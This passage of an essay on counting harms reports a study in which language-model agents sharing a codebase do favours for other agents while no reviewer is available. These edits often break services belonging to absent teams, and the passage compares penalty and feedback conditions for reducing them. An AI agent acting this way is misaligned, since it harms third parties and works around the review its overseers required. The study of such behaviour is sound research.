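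It is therefore better to record each person's loss separately and leave the trade-off for a later step. Billy's family could then learn what the hospital did to him, regardless of what it did for the other five.

### Teams that are absent

It is easy to leave people who take no part in an interaction out of the count of who is harmed. In October 2026, *The Helpful Agent Problem* reported experiments with language-model agents that share a codebase. Each agent can edit only its own files and must ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer is unavailable, an agent often does another agent a favour by editing its own file to suit that agent's task. Other teams who are not in the conversation may have services that depend on the file.

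The experiments count a change as harmful if it lowers the reward of anyone except the party it was meant to help. In practice, a favour counts as harming an absent team if that team's tests fail afterwards and pass again once the experimenters undo the favour. Every trap has a safe solution. In one, an agent needs larger pages of results for its own service. Raising the page-size limit for everyone breaks another team's service, but adding a separate limit for the agent's service does no damage.

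A penalty on harmful favours nearly halved the share of favours that did harm. Some agents stopped helping, and others found a safer way to help. Across the 200 tasks in each condition, harmful favours fell from about 68 to 34 and harmless ones rose from about 87 to 107, so agents did slightly fewer favours overall.

The penalty alone does not explain the drop in harmful favours, because these agents also received repeated feedback about the harm they had done. In a separate condition without the penalty, agents learned after each task exactly which change had broken another team's tests. They did about 36 harmful favours and 138 harmless ones, so feedback without the penalty prevented nearly as much damage, and the agents fulfilled more requests. With one model and only 20 runs per condition, the small difference in harmful favours means little.

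Both methods relied on the absent teams' tests, so if a team had none, an agent could have broken its service without receiving a penalty or feedback.
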